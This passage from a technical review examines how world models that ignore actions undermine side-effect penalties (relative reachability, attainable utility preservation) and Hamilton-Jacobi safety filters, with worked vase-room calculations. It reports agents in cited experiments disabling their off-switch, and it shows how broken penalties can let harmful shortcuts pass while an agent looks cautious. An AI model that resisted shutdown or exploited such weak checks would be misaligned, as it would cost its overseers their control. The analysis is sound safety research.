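Narrow training data appears to be part of the cause. When Chen and colleagues trained the same six models on a wider mix of actions, path error fell in every one. Their own model, WorldSync, also uses this wider mix.

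### Familiar actions in unfamiliar combinations

Nam and colleagues' AnyGoal benchmark combines familiar states and actions in rare ways, so a model's failures on it can't be explained by the actions being new.

It starts from four simulated tasks: moving between two rooms, pushing a T-shaped block (Push-T), inserting a peg and moving a cube. Eight variants change the goal. Four need only free movement, such as going to a corner without touching the block, and four need contact, such as pulling the peg out instead of pushing it in. Statistical checks confirmed that each variant's positions, angles and actions, taken individually, were well within the range of the training data.

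Nam and colleagues tested five models that work from images. They also tested three predictors that received the true positions and angles from the simulator, so a poor image encoder can't explain their errors. All the models trained only on the original tasks. The table gives the percentage of successful planning attempts for one of the true-state predictors and three of the image models. The Sensorimotor World Model is a joint-embedding model trained partly to recover the action from consecutive latent states. DINO-WM predicts the features that a fixed image encoder produces.

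| Task | True-state predictor | LeWM | Sensorimotor | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (original) | 93 | 85 | 85 | 74 |
| Avoid the block (free) | 100 | 27 | 85 | 11 |
| Stack on the target (contact) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 41 |
| Push away from the target (contact) | 81 | 57 | 51 | 42 |
| Insert the peg (original) | 74 | 27 | 70 | 35 |
| Avoid the peg (free) | 92 | 28 | 74 | 37 |
| Extract the peg (contact) | 17 | 6 | 24 | 11 |
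| Move the cube (original) | 30 | 31 | 73 | 60 |
| Move without the cube (free) | 95 | 7 | 75 | 89 |
| Grasp the cube diagonally (contact) | 19 | 27 | 52 | 55 |

With true states, planning worked better in free movement than on the original task and worse wherever the robot had to touch something. The two-room task fits this pattern, since the same predictor succeeded every time on both the original and the variant.

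Prediction error shows a similar split. Two of the three true-state predictors use transformers, a common type of neural network. Over five environment steps, their errors on the contact variants were 13 to about 1,000 times as large as on the original tasks. On the free variants, their errors were at most 1.5 times as large, except for movement without the cube, where they were 14 and 30 times as large. The third predictor departed from this pattern on the cube, where its error fell on both variants.

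Some of these ratios are large because the starting errors were tiny. The predictor in the table had a squared error of 0.000005 on Push-T, so a 476-fold increase raises it only to about 0.002.

The contact results don't show on their own that the models ignored actions, because a model could use the action and still get the physics of an unfamiliar collision wrong. The free-movement results are more suggestive. Avoiding the block only requires moving around on a flat surface, and the true-state predictor succeeded every time, but LeWM's success rate fell from 85% to 27%. The encoder must be at least part of the problem there, because the images show combinations of positions that were rare in training. The sensorimotor model stayed at 85% on the same variant, so keeping information about actions in the latent state may have helped, though that model did badly at stacking.

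### Where LeWM responds least

AnyGoal's most direct evidence is the sensitivity score mentioned earlier. Written out for a state s with recorded action a, and a fixed set A of alternative actions, it is

S(s) = (1/|A|) Σ_{a′ in A} ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖

where φ is the model's internal representation of the prediction and |A| is the number of actions in the set. For LeWM, Nam and colleagues took φ from the output of each layer of the predictor and averaged the scores.

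Each set contained nine actions from within the range of the training data. In Push-T these were staying still and moving in eight directions. Choosing actions for the peg task was harder, because its actions are five motor commands with no obvious directions. The team ran candidate commands in the simulator and chose nine that moved the hand to points on a roughly even grid.

The Push-T pattern described earlier appeared in all four original tasks, as the loss calculation predicts. Scores were lower where the goal left the expert little choice, such as when the arm was carrying the peg towards the slot, or when the gripper was near the table in the cube task, where the expert mostly moved up or down.

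A low score can be correct where actions have little effect, and Nam and colleagues did not divide the score by the true effect. This explanation is least plausible for Push-T, because an agent far from the block is crossing empty space, and the same command should move it about the same distance wherever it is. The score also measures changes inside the predictor, some of which may not affect the final prediction.

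### What do these samples represent?

These studies cover simulated robots and computer games, and most of the models they tested learned from recordings of someone pursuing a goal. Chen et al. and Nam et al. also deliberately looked for actions that the training data covered poorly. The results show that the fault exists in several types of model, but they can't be used to estimate what percentage of all world models have it.

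Even in robotics, some evidence suggests that not all world models ignore actions. For example, the model in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* distinguished between six policies. None of the three main studies tested RoboJEPA, so they don't show whether the problem is smaller at its scale.

The measurements are also incomplete. Gan et al. and Nam et al. measured how predictions changed when the action changed, but not how the true outcome would have changed. Chen et al. had the true outcome but did not report how predictions changed between actions. The action-perturbation metric of Gaggar et al. uses both the change in prediction and the true outcome, but has so far been applied to only one model on two tasks.

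A small study from outside this group suggests that the weak incentive is common in game recordings. In *Zero-shot World Models via Search in Memory*, Malato and Hautamäki (2025) built world models that search stored recordings for a similar moment and copy what came next, without learning a transition rule. The search covers either all the recordings or only moments with the same action. In one-step prediction, dropping the action made no difference to one version and slightly improved another. Requiring the same action leaves fewer moments to choose from, which can reduce accuracy more than knowing the action improves it. The tests used only 20 starting points per task. They show how little the action helped prediction in those games, but they don't show how a trained network would use it.

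### Driving and interactive video

Driving models do better on simple tests. *CtrlWAM* (2026) kept the opening scene fixed and changed the command. The generated view moved forward less when the command was to stop, and moved further past parked cars when it was to accelerate. *HelloWorld* (2026) generated left turns, right turns and two extreme lane changes from given scenes. Its evidence is mostly example images, which show that the model can follow such commands but not how often it fails.

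There is good reason to expect driving models to respond to steering, because the camera is attached to the car. A turn changes almost every pixel, so a model that ignored it would predict the next frame badly. This reason is weaker for effects on other road users, because a pedestrian takes up a small part of the image and the recordings contain few collisions. A model might move the camera correctly through a scene and still fail to show that the car would hit someone.

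Zhang and colleagues found that two driving models failed to match the true outcome of an alternative manoeuvre, but they attribute this to the missing later evidence described above, not to ignored actions. When they placed that evidence in the new view and used the same models to fill in the rest, the match improved substantially. Their test covered only short periods in which other road users would not react to the change.

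Ordinary driving logs record only one future for each moment, which makes it hard to test a model's predictions for other actions. *BranchDrive* (2026) addresses this with a dataset in which a simulator produces the outcomes of several actions from the same situation. The paper warns against treating these simulated outcomes as exact real-world ones.

A model could still do well on average and fail in the dangerous cases. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, calls average urban driving a weak test and recommends reporting rare events separately. A model that responds to everyday steering might not respond to an emergency swerve, which is rare in its training data.

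The three main studies did not test the large interactive video models that let a user steer through a generated scene. A user of these models would notice within seconds if the main movement keys did nothing. But a fault in a rarely used action, or in an action's effect on something out of view, could go unnoticed for much longer, and finding it would require comparing the model with a real game engine.

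### Language models that predict the effects of actions

Some AI agents act through text, for example by running commands or clicking on web pages. A *language world model* predicts what such an agent will see next. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes one that covers seven domains, including web browsing, phone apps and software engineering. The model receives the interaction history and the agent's current action. In one of the paper's examples, an agent runs a Python script, and the model has to work out from the array sizes that the script will run out of memory.

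*CivWorldBench* (2026) tests how well language models forecast quantities, infer what agents believe and predict the effect of an intervention in simulated societies with many agents. Most models predicted the direction of the effect better than chance, so they were not ignoring the intervention. But nearly all of them scored worse at predicting its size than a baseline that always predicts no effect.

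A model can respond to an action and still be less accurate than a baseline that predicts no change. If an intervention lowers a quantity by 10 and the model predicts a fall of 25, the model's error is 15 and the baseline's is 10. The models in *CivWorldBench* made errors both above and below the true value, so multiplying every prediction by one correction factor would not fix them.

This fault would make a side-effect penalty too high for some actions and too low for others, whereas the fault in the Minecraft model would make it close to zero for all of them. A penalty that is too low would still allow a harmful action.

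Models that forecast well did not always predict interventions well. GLM-5.3 forecast quantities better than the other tested models, but Sol was better at predicting the direction of an intervention's effect.

Other tests of language world models are less demanding. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), a grader receives the action an agent took in a text game and judges whether the model predicted its effect correctly. This can catch a model that predicts success when the action failed, but it can't show whether the prediction would have changed if the agent had done something else.

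In text environments, a model that ignores the action often predicts poorly, because the next message depends so directly on the action. Opening a drawer and walking to the kitchen, for example, produce different descriptions. Different computer commands are less reliably followed by different output. On many systems, deleting a file and renaming it both print nothing when they succeed, so a model that learns only to predict the next output can treat the two as the same, although one of them destroys the file.

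## What happens to penalties for side effects?

A side-effect penalty lowers an agent's reward when the agent changes the world more than its task requires. Two well-known versions, *relative reachability* and *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), compare the result of an action with the result of doing nothing. If a world model predicts both results, the difference between them shrinks when the model responds too weakly to actions and disappears when it ignores them. The outcome is different if the agent observes one of the results instead of predicting it. The vase figures below are calculated from the published formulas, not measured.

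### How relative reachability works

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give most of these penalties a common form:

reward = task reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state used for comparison, d measures how far the current state deviates from it, and the weight λ sets how large the penalty is for a given deviation.

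Relative reachability measures deviation by how much harder it has become to reach other states. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, by researchers at DeepMind, defines the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ_r^N]

Here N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and γ_r is a discount between 0 and 1. If γ_r is 1, speed doesn't matter and R is the best achievable chance of ever reaching y.

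The paper's preferred baseline is the *stepwise inaction baseline*, the state s′ that would have followed if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action. If s is the state that did follow, the penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states z in the set S:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_z max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

The vase room has two states, intact and broken. A robot in a room with an intact vase can reach both, by leaving the vase alone or by breaking it. Once the vase is broken, it can only reach the broken state. With γ_r at 1, taking the short cut therefore has these effects:

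- the reachability of "intact" falls from 1 to 0, a loss of 1
- the reachability of "broken" stays at 1, a loss of 0

The average loss is 0.5, which is the correct penalty for the short cut. The penalty for waiting is 0.

### When the model predicts both outcomes

A planner considers the short cut before taking it, so it has to predict the state after the short cut and the state after waiting. The world model gives each possible state a probability, and the planner can average reachability over those states. With response fraction b, the predicted chance that the vase stays intact is lower by b after the short cut than after waiting. The penalty is then 0.5b, which is 0.05 when b is 0.1 and zero when the model ignores actions.

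Some planners draw sample futures instead of averaging over them. With a fully insensitive model, the chance of drawing an intact vase for the baseline and a broken one for the short cut is 0.98 × 0.02, so the average penalty is about 0.01. If the planner also draws two separate samples for waiting, they differ just as often, so waiting gets the same average penalty. The penalty is no longer zero, but it still gives the robot no reason to prefer waiting.

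Delayed harm raises a further problem. Suppose a robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will drop it off the end two steps later. Immediately after the action, the vase is intact in both states. The DeepMind paper therefore adds *inaction rollouts*, which follow both states forward while the robot does nothing more. But a fully insensitive model predicts that doing nothing leads to whatever usually followed under the behaviour policy. If the expert always took vases off the belt, the model will wrongly predict that this vase is taken off too, and putting it on the belt will look harmless.

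### When the agent observes what it did

An agent that learns by trial and error acts first, sees the result and then receives the penalty, so it only has to predict the baseline. In the DeepMind experiments, for example, the agents observed the results of their own actions in small gridworlds, and a perfect model of the environment supplied the outcome of doing nothing.

Suppose a fully insensitive model replaces the perfect one. It predicts that the vase would have broken anyway with probability p, the share of breakages in the training data for that situation. The baseline reachability of "intact" is then 1 − p, and its observed reachability after the short cut is 0. The penalty is 0.5(1 − p):

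| Share of breakages in the data | Penalty for breaking the vase |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 2% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.05 |

The penalty stays almost the same if past behaviour was harmless, but shrinks if the harm was routine. With the 2% used throughout the vase example, the robot's penalty would be only slightly smaller than the true one.

The robot receives this penalty only after the vase has broken. That may be acceptable in a simulator, where the robot can learn from many broken vases, but it can't help a planner reject the shortcut in advance.

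This result also depends on penalising only losses of reachability. The DeepMind paper tested another version that penalises gains too. After a harmless action, the vase is intact, but the insensitive model predicts that it would have been broken with probability p. The action therefore appears to have made "intact" more reachable, and its penalty is 0.5p. If p is 0.9, that penalty is 0.45, compared with 0.05 for breaking the vase, so the penalty favours the harmful action.

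### Reachability is a prediction too

The function R contains a maximum over policies. If an agent calculates R with a fully insensitive model, the predicted future is the same for every policy, so taking the maximum has no effect. R(x; y) then measures how readily the behaviour policy would have reached y rather than how readily the agent could reach it.

Suppose the expert never entered a storeroom, and the robot locks the storeroom door and drops the key down a drain. The robot can no longer reach any state in which it is inside. But the model already gave those states a reachability of zero, so the predicted loss is zero. Observing the locked door does not help, because the model is wrong about what the robot could have reached before locking it.

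The DeepMind agents built R from the transitions they experienced. They started by treating every state as unreachable from every other, then added routes as they found them. Because they explored at random for much of their training, they could find routes that an expert would never use, unlike an agent that learned only from expert recordings.

An older penalty, *unreachability*, can fail in the opposite direction. It equals 1 − R(s; s′), so it is at its maximum of 1 whenever the agent can't get back to the baseline state. In one DeepMind test, a conveyor belt carried sushi towards a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent couldn't return to it whatever it did, so the penalty was always 1 and the agent behaved much as it would have with no penalty.

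An action-insensitive model could also give every action the maximum penalty. This might happen if it predicts a blurred mixture of intact and broken vases as the baseline, because that mixture may not match any real state. A constant penalty of 1 distinguishes between actions no better than a constant penalty of 0, but it is easier to notice because an operator would see the maximum on every step.

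### Which baselines need a prediction?

The baseline determines how much the penalty relies on the world model. The DeepMind paper compared three baselines, and the table adds what a model that ignores actions entirely would supply for each.

| Baseline | Comparison state | With a fully insensitive model | Known drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state when the agent began | Correct, because the agent observed it | The agent may stop changes that others cause |
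| Inaction | What would have happened if the agent had never acted | The behaviour policy's usual course of events | The agent may undo its own work |
| Stepwise inaction | What would have happened without the latest action | The behaviour policy's usual next step | Harm costs nothing if doing nothing would also cause it |

Using the starting state as the baseline requires no prediction, but it gives the agent bad incentives in a changing environment. In the sushi test, agents using relative reachability with this baseline took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. In another test, agents using the inaction baseline earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, then put it back on the belt because it would have broken if they had never acted. The stepwise baseline avoided both problems. So the baseline that worked best in these tests requires the agent to know what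 would have happened if it had done nothing.

Doing nothing isn't always a good baseline. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will crash and spill the coffee anyway, so a stepwise penalty would not count spilt coffee as a side effect. An insensitive model might accidentally help here. If it was trained on competent drivers, it would predict that the car stays on the road with the coffee in the cup, even if the driver does nothing. The penalty would then count the spill if the agent observed it. The DeepMind paper suggests following the road as a better baseline, though it notes that such baselines are hard to define for every task.

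Lindner and colleagues also discuss how a penalty for side effects can fail when the agent predicts too well. In a chaotic environment, even a small movement eventually changes almost everything, including the exact weather weeks later. A penalty on every difference would then stop the agent from acting at all. One response is to describe the world more coarsely, so that trivial differences are ignored. Another is to limit the agent's ability to predict, but Lindner and colleagues reject this because the agent needs that ability to minimise side effects.

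Some insensitivity would therefore be useful if it applied only to effects that nobody cares about. Ordinary training gives no reason to expect this, because it favours effects that are common and take up much of the observation. A broken vase may be rare and take up only a small part of the observation.

In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid the baseline, pointing out that finding it requires counterfactual reasoning and a known causal model. They trained a function h on observed sequences of states so that its value tends to rise over time. States with more broken vases should then score higher, because vases break more often than they mend. The penalty is the rise in h from one state to the next, or zero if h falls.

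This penalty makes no comparison between actions, so an agent that observes its next state can use it without a world model. But it also penalizes the agent for irreversible changes that other people cause, which could recreate the incentive to take away the sushi. In addition, h still depends on who collected the data. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of a craftsman who repairs broken pottery. From recordings of his work, h could learn that broken vases come first and intact ones later. They avoid this by collecting data with random actions, which explore complex environments poorly.

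A planner that uses h must still predict the next state. If the model predicts the same next state for every action, the penalty is also the same for every action.

### How attainable utility preservation works

Relative reachability treats every state as equally important. AUP instead measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) found that even randomly generated goals could work. Breaking equipment in a factory, for example, makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers really wanted.

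The ability to pursue goal i is a *Q-value*. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect for that goal if it takes action a in state s and then does as well as possible, with later rewards discounted. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

and the agent's adjusted reward is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

SCALE makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. SCALE can be the sum of the Q-values for doing nothing, or the penalty for some mild action.

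AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues include gains because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that gain. In their tests, agents using either relative reachability or a version of AUP that counted only losses disabled the off-switch.

Suppose the vase room has one auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 for each future step on which the vase is intact. With a discount of 0.9, an intact vase has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and a broken vase has a value of 0. Suppose also that the short cut gets 0.5 more task reward than waiting, λ is 1, and SCALE is the Q-value of waiting. With correct predictions, the scaled penalty for the short cut is (10 − 0)/10 = 1. The short cut scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and waiting scores 0, so the robot waits.

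Now let the robot calculate the Q-values from a model with response fraction b:

- Q(waiting) = 10 × (1 − 0.02(1 − b))
- Q(short cut) = Q(waiting) − 10b

The scaled penalty is b / (0.98 + 0.02b), which exceeds the gain of 0.5 only if b is greater than 0.49/0.99, or about 0.495. The robot therefore takes the shortcut if its model predicts less than about half of the action's true effect.

| Response fraction b | Q, waiting | Q, short cut | Scaled penalty | Score of the short cut | Weight needed to reject it |
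|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | above 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 9.9 | 4.9 | 0.505 | −0.005 | above 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 9.82 | 8.82 | 0.102 | 0.398 | above 4.91 |
| 0.01 | 9.80 | 9.70 | 0.010 | 0.490 | above 49 |
| 0 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 0 | 0.5 | none is enough |

These Q-values use the model for the next step only and assume the robot values the resulting state correctly. If the robot also uses the model for every later step, both Q-values fall by the same factor, which cancels in the division. If the Q-values also include the auxiliary reward for the present step, the threshold moves to about 0.55. The exact threshold has no special significance, because it depends mainly on how much the robot gains by taking the short cut.

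### Would a larger weight help?

If the penalty is too small, λ can be raised. The last column of the table shows that this works as long as the model's predictions vary at least slightly with the action.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proves a general version of this for a penalty that replaces AUP's Q-values with any set of scores. Let B be the largest amount by which any action beats the baseline action on the main task, and suppose every harmful action has a penalty of at least κ. Then any weight of B/κ or more rules out all harmful actions, if the agent prefers the baseline in a tie. For the vase with b at 0.1, B/κ is 0.5/0.102, or about 4.9, which matches the table. If κ is zero, no such weight exists. The paper also guarantees that a finite weight can always force the agent back to the baseline, but only if every other action has a penalty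 above zero.

They also describe an automatic way to set the weight. After each step, λ changes by η(loss − α), where α is the acceptable rate of harm and η is a step size. In an example with η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, each broken vase counts as a loss of 1, λ starts at zero, and the robot gets a new vase each time. A robot with a perfect model will break 6 vases before the weight is high enough to stop it. With b at 0.1 it will break 52, and with b at 0.01, about 516. If b is zero, λ rises forever and the robot keeps breaking vases. An operator could at least see from the rising weight that something was wrong, provided that somebody reported the breakages.

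Raising the weight causes problems when the model is insensitive to only some actions. A weight of 5 might correct the penalty for a short cut whose effect the model understates tenfold, but it would also multiply the penalty for every action the model predicts correctly. In the gridworlds of *Conservative Agency*, reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced all the auxiliary Q-values to zero. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore 1, so with a weight above 1 the agent never finished its task.

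Turner and colleagues suggest that designers could start with a high penalty weight and lower it until the agent becomes useful. If the agent's world model ignored actions entirely, the penalty would never restrain the agent, which would therefore be useful at any weight. A designer following this procedure would stop at the first weight tried, and might conclude that the agent was both very cautious and very capable.

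### What does scaling do when everything is close to zero?

The result depends on which of the two ways of scaling is used. If SCALE is the total value of doing nothing, it stays near 10 in the vase example even when the model ignores actions. The penalty goes to zero, so the ratio of the penalty to SCALE does too.

If SCALE is the penalty of a mild reference action, dividing by it corrects for a model that understates all effects by the same factor, because the penalty and SCALE shrink together. Suppose that nudging a cushion, the reference action, truly changes the auxiliary values by 0.1 and breaking the vase changes them by 10, a ratio of 100. If the model predicts only a tenth of each effect, the changes become 0.01 and 1, and the ratio is still 100.

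The correction fails if the model predicts the effects of the reference action better than those of the harmful one. If it correctly predicts the effect on the cushion but only a tenth of the damage to the vase, the ratio falls to 10. I expect this case to be common, since a designer will probably choose an everyday action as the reference, and everyday actions are better represented in the data. The ratio is 0/0 when the model ignores both actions, and when it almost ignores them, small random errors in its predictions could make the ratio almost anything.

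Turner had dealt with the zero case earlier, in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a 2018 post on the forum LessWrong under the name TurnTrout. The reference action in that proposal sends a signal to a device that makes one paperclip. The penalty for this action is the *impact unit*, and the agent may cause only a limited number of units. If the unit is zero, a special rule gives every action except doing nothing a penalty of 1.01. The agent's goal can never be worth more than 1, so the agent will always choose to do nothing. Turner adds that the agent could signal that it has entered this mode, so that its operators can take it offline.

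This rule would catch a fully insensitive model. The model would predict the same outcome for making a paperclip as for doing nothing, so the unit would be zero and the agent would stop, which would make the failure noticeable.

The rule would catch less in practice, because learned models rarely give exactly equal predictions. Even the collapsed Minecraft model described earlier showed a gap of 0.002 between real and zero actions. The rule doesn't apply when the unit is tiny but not zero, though dividing by such a unit makes other penalties large, so the agent will probably still do very little. The more serious problem is a model that predicts the paperclip device correctly but ignores the short cut, because the unit then looks normal and the penalty for breaking the vase is still zero.

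One extension of the proposal could also hide a warning. The post suggests using the smallest non-zero impact among 50 similar actions, to guard against a reference action with an unusually large effect. Read literally, this discards the zeros, so the agent would stop only if the model predicted no effect for all 50.

A commenter on the LessWrong version pointed out that a fixed penalty of 1.01 for every action would satisfy nearly all of the post's criteria for a good impact measure, although an agent with that penalty could do nothing useful. Stopping is the right response when a model no longer captures the effects of actions, but *Conservative Agency* has no rule that would make the agent stop. It requires SCALE to be above zero and, in its experiments, sets SCALE to the total value of doing nothing, which stays large when the model fails.

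### Can AUP do without a world model?

A defender of AUP could reply that it doesn't need a world model, because an agent can learn Q-values directly from experience. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) did this in SafeLife, a set of games based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules determine which cells on a grid live or die. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells, and the side-effect score measured how much it disturbed green cells that didn't affect its reward.

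The team had the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress what the agent saw into a single number. That number was the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning Q-values for it, then trained on the real task with those Q-values fixed and no scaling. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

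| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove cells | About 75% | Similar |

The auxiliary Q-values must have responded to actions. If they had been the same for every action, the penalty would have been zero, and training would have been no different from ordinary training on the task. That would make the 72% cut in side effects on the easy version hard to explain. AUP can therefore work in a fairly complex environment without a world model.

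### Learned Q-values can ignore actions as well

The risk remains without a world model. AUP uses only the differences between a Q-function's outputs for different actions. If one action dominates the data, the Q-function can fit the data well while ignoring its action input, just as a world model can.

A network can predict the total reward quite well and still get the difference between actions wrong, because that difference is small compared with the total. With SafeLife's discount of 0.97, a steady reward of 1 per step is worth about 33 in total, so an action that makes the agent miss one step of this reward changes the total by only 3%. Turner and colleagues found a related effect in their gridworlds, where performance fell as the discount approached 1 because the auxiliary Q-values needed more data to learn.

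Even a simple table of Q-values can give a false penalty of zero. If every entry starts at the same value and the agent has tried neither the short cut nor waiting in some state, the entries for those two actions are equal and the penalty is zero. *Conservative Agency* proves that the penalty converges to the correct value, but the proof assumes that the agent keeps exploring indefinitely. The paper's agents explored at random for the first 4,000 of their 6,000 episodes, which gave them far more variety than expert recordings contain.

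By the same proof, the error in the penalty is at most the sum of the errors in the Q-values for the action and for doing nothing. The insensitive vase model has the largest error this allows. It gives waiting a value of 9.8 when the true value is 10, and the short cut a value of 9.8 when the true value is 0. The errors of 0.2 and 9.8 add up to 10, so the model's penalty is 0 when it should be 10.

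The SafeLife results hint at weak Q-values but don't include a direct measurement of them. When Turner and colleagues compressed the screen into more numbers, the auxiliary rewards became harder to learn and side effects mostly increased. They suggest that the cause was a poorly learned Q-function. In another version, the auxiliary reward was a random combination of pixels. On the cell-removal task, that version had about the same reward and side effects as an agent with no penalty. A Q-function that ignored actions would produce this result, but so would a low penalty weight. The listed weight for that version was 0.001, a hundredth of the final weight in the main version.

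The team also proposed directly learning each action's advantage over doing nothing, instead of learning two large totals and subtracting them. Training would then go entirely toward the difference that the penalty uses. This method would still need data in which the agent tried both the action and doing nothing.

### What an agent loses without a model

Learning Q-values directly can also make the penalty far too small, as *Conservative Agency* shows with an off-switch example. An agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within its first two steps. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is running. If the agent does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so doing nothing has almost as high a Q-value as disabling the switch. The penalty for disabling it on the first step is therefore only 1. With the paper's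 discount of 0.996, the correct penalty is 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250.

The solution is to compare the predicted result of disabling the switch and then doing nothing with that of doing nothing throughout, which requires a model. The agent is still running in the first future and off in the second. In the paper's tests, the agent that learned everything from experience disabled the switch at the usual penalty weight, while an agent that planned with a perfect model left it alone.

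Replacing the perfect model with an insensitive one would undo the improvement, because both predicted futures would end in the same state. The penalty would fall to zero, below the 1 that the agent gets without a model. An agent that needs to account for delayed effects can't avoid this problem by dropping the world model.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have run relative reachability or AUP on a learned model of the next state. *Conservative Agency* combined learned Q-values with perfect models, the DeepMind paper used a perfect model for its baseline, and the SafeLife study used no model of the next state.

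*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent work. It uses a gridworld based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent learns Q-values for random rewards from its own experience and uses them to compute an AUP-style penalty. At the end of training in the simplest layout, the agent left 4% of vats unbroken without the penalty and 99.5% with it. When a person was trapped in the vat, an agent with only the penalty almost always left the vat intact and the person inside. Getting the agent to rescue the person required a separate reward based on that person's situation. The Q-values clearly distinguished smashing a vat from leaving it alone, but the agent had practised both.

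*Look Back* (November 2026) describes a more suitable kind of model, a learned world model that makes counterfactual predictions. One version is trained on pairs of trajectories that have different actions but the same chance events. The paper uses the predictions to work out how much an action contributed to a reward, not to penalise side effects.

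## What happens to a safety filter that searches for a safe action?

A safety filter replaces a proposed action when it predicts no safe way to continue afterwards. If its world model ignores actions, the filter either accepts every action in a given state or rejects them all, and any substitute it picks is arbitrary. Researchers have seen failures that resemble both outcomes in experiments, but have not traced them to a measured lack of response to actions in the world model.

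### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is a control theory method for finding states that are not failures yet but make failure certain. One example is the moment after the robot in the Skittles experiment yanks up the bottom of the open bag.

It starts with a *margin* ℓ(s), a number that is negative if state s is a failure and positive otherwise. The *value* V(s) is the lowest margin the robot will meet from s onwards if it always acts as safely as possible. With f(s, a) as the next state, it satisfies

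V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max_a V(f(s, a))}

The value is the smaller of the present margin and the best value that any action can lead to. If this value is negative, no sequence of actions avoids failure. Unlike relative reachability, this method uses no baseline.

In the vase room, the margin is 1 if the vase is intact and −1 if it is broken. While the vase is intact, waiting leads to a value of 1 and taking the short cut leads to −1. The maximum is 1, so the state is safe and waiting is the safest action.

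### From camera images to a filter

Nobody has written an equation for sweets sliding around in a soft bag. Nakamura and colleagues therefore labelled camera images as spilled or not spilled and trained a classifier on the latent states to supply the margin. They then learned the value by trial and error inside the world model, without spilling any more sweets. Their update adds a discount γ, slightly below 1, which gives later failures less weight:

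V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), max_a E[V(z′)]}

Here z is the latent state, z′ is the next latent state the model predicts for action a, and E is the average over the model's predictions.

When the robot is working, the filter predicts the next latent state for the proposed action. If that state's value is above a threshold (0.3 for the Skittles robot), the action goes ahead. Otherwise a second network, the *safety policy*, takes over. It was trained to choose the action with the highest predicted value.

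The filter reduced spills by a policy that lifted the bag by the wrong end, from 11 of 15 runs to 4 of 15. It also let a better policy lift the bag normally, so it wasn't rejecting everything. But a filter could do all this by recognising a bad grasp, without comparing any actions. A test in which a person steered the arm gives better evidence that the filter compared actions. With the same bad grasp, it blocked a sharp upward pull but allowed slower sideways movement. The world model's training data was varied, since 1,000 of its 1,300 recordings used random actions.

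### When every action leads to the same prediction

If a world model ignores actions completely, the maximum has no effect, as with relative reachability. Writing f̂(s) for the single predicted next state, the equation becomes

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), V(f̂(s))}

Applying this repeatedly gives the lowest margin along one predicted future. That future follows the behaviour policy, so the value measures whether past behaviour led to failure from s, not whether the robot could avoid failure.

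When the world model ignores actions, the filter compares the same number with its threshold in a given state, whatever action the robot proposes. It can still detect dangerous states, but it can't distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones.

The safety policy also has no basis for choosing an action, because every action ties for the highest value. A program that goes through a list of actions might take the first one. A neural network that learns from how the value changes with the action would get no training signal, so its choice would depend on its starting weights. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that adjusts the proposed action smoothly. It doubled task completion compared with switching filters, which replace the action. With a model that ignores actions, no adjustment would change the predicted safety.

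A partial response causes a different problem. Suppose the vase model has response fraction b for the next step, and the values of the resulting states are correct. The expected value after the short cut is 0.96 − 1.96b. With a threshold of zero, the filter wrongly accepts the short cut if b is below about 0.49. A threshold of 0.3 lowers this limit to about 0.34. Waiting still has the higher value whenever b is above zero, so the safety policy would choose correctly, but below the limit the filter never switches to it.

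### Accept everything or reject everything?

The filter's behavior depends on how often the data contain failures and how far ahead the filter looks. Suppose the robot stays in the vase room, and a fully insensitive model predicts the same chance of breakage at every step. The table gives the expected value after either action, calculated from the discounted equation. The correct values are 1 for waiting and −1 for the short cut.

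| Breakages per step in the data | Value with γ = 0.9 | Value with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 2% | 0.66 | −0.34 |
| 30% | −0.62 | −0.95 |

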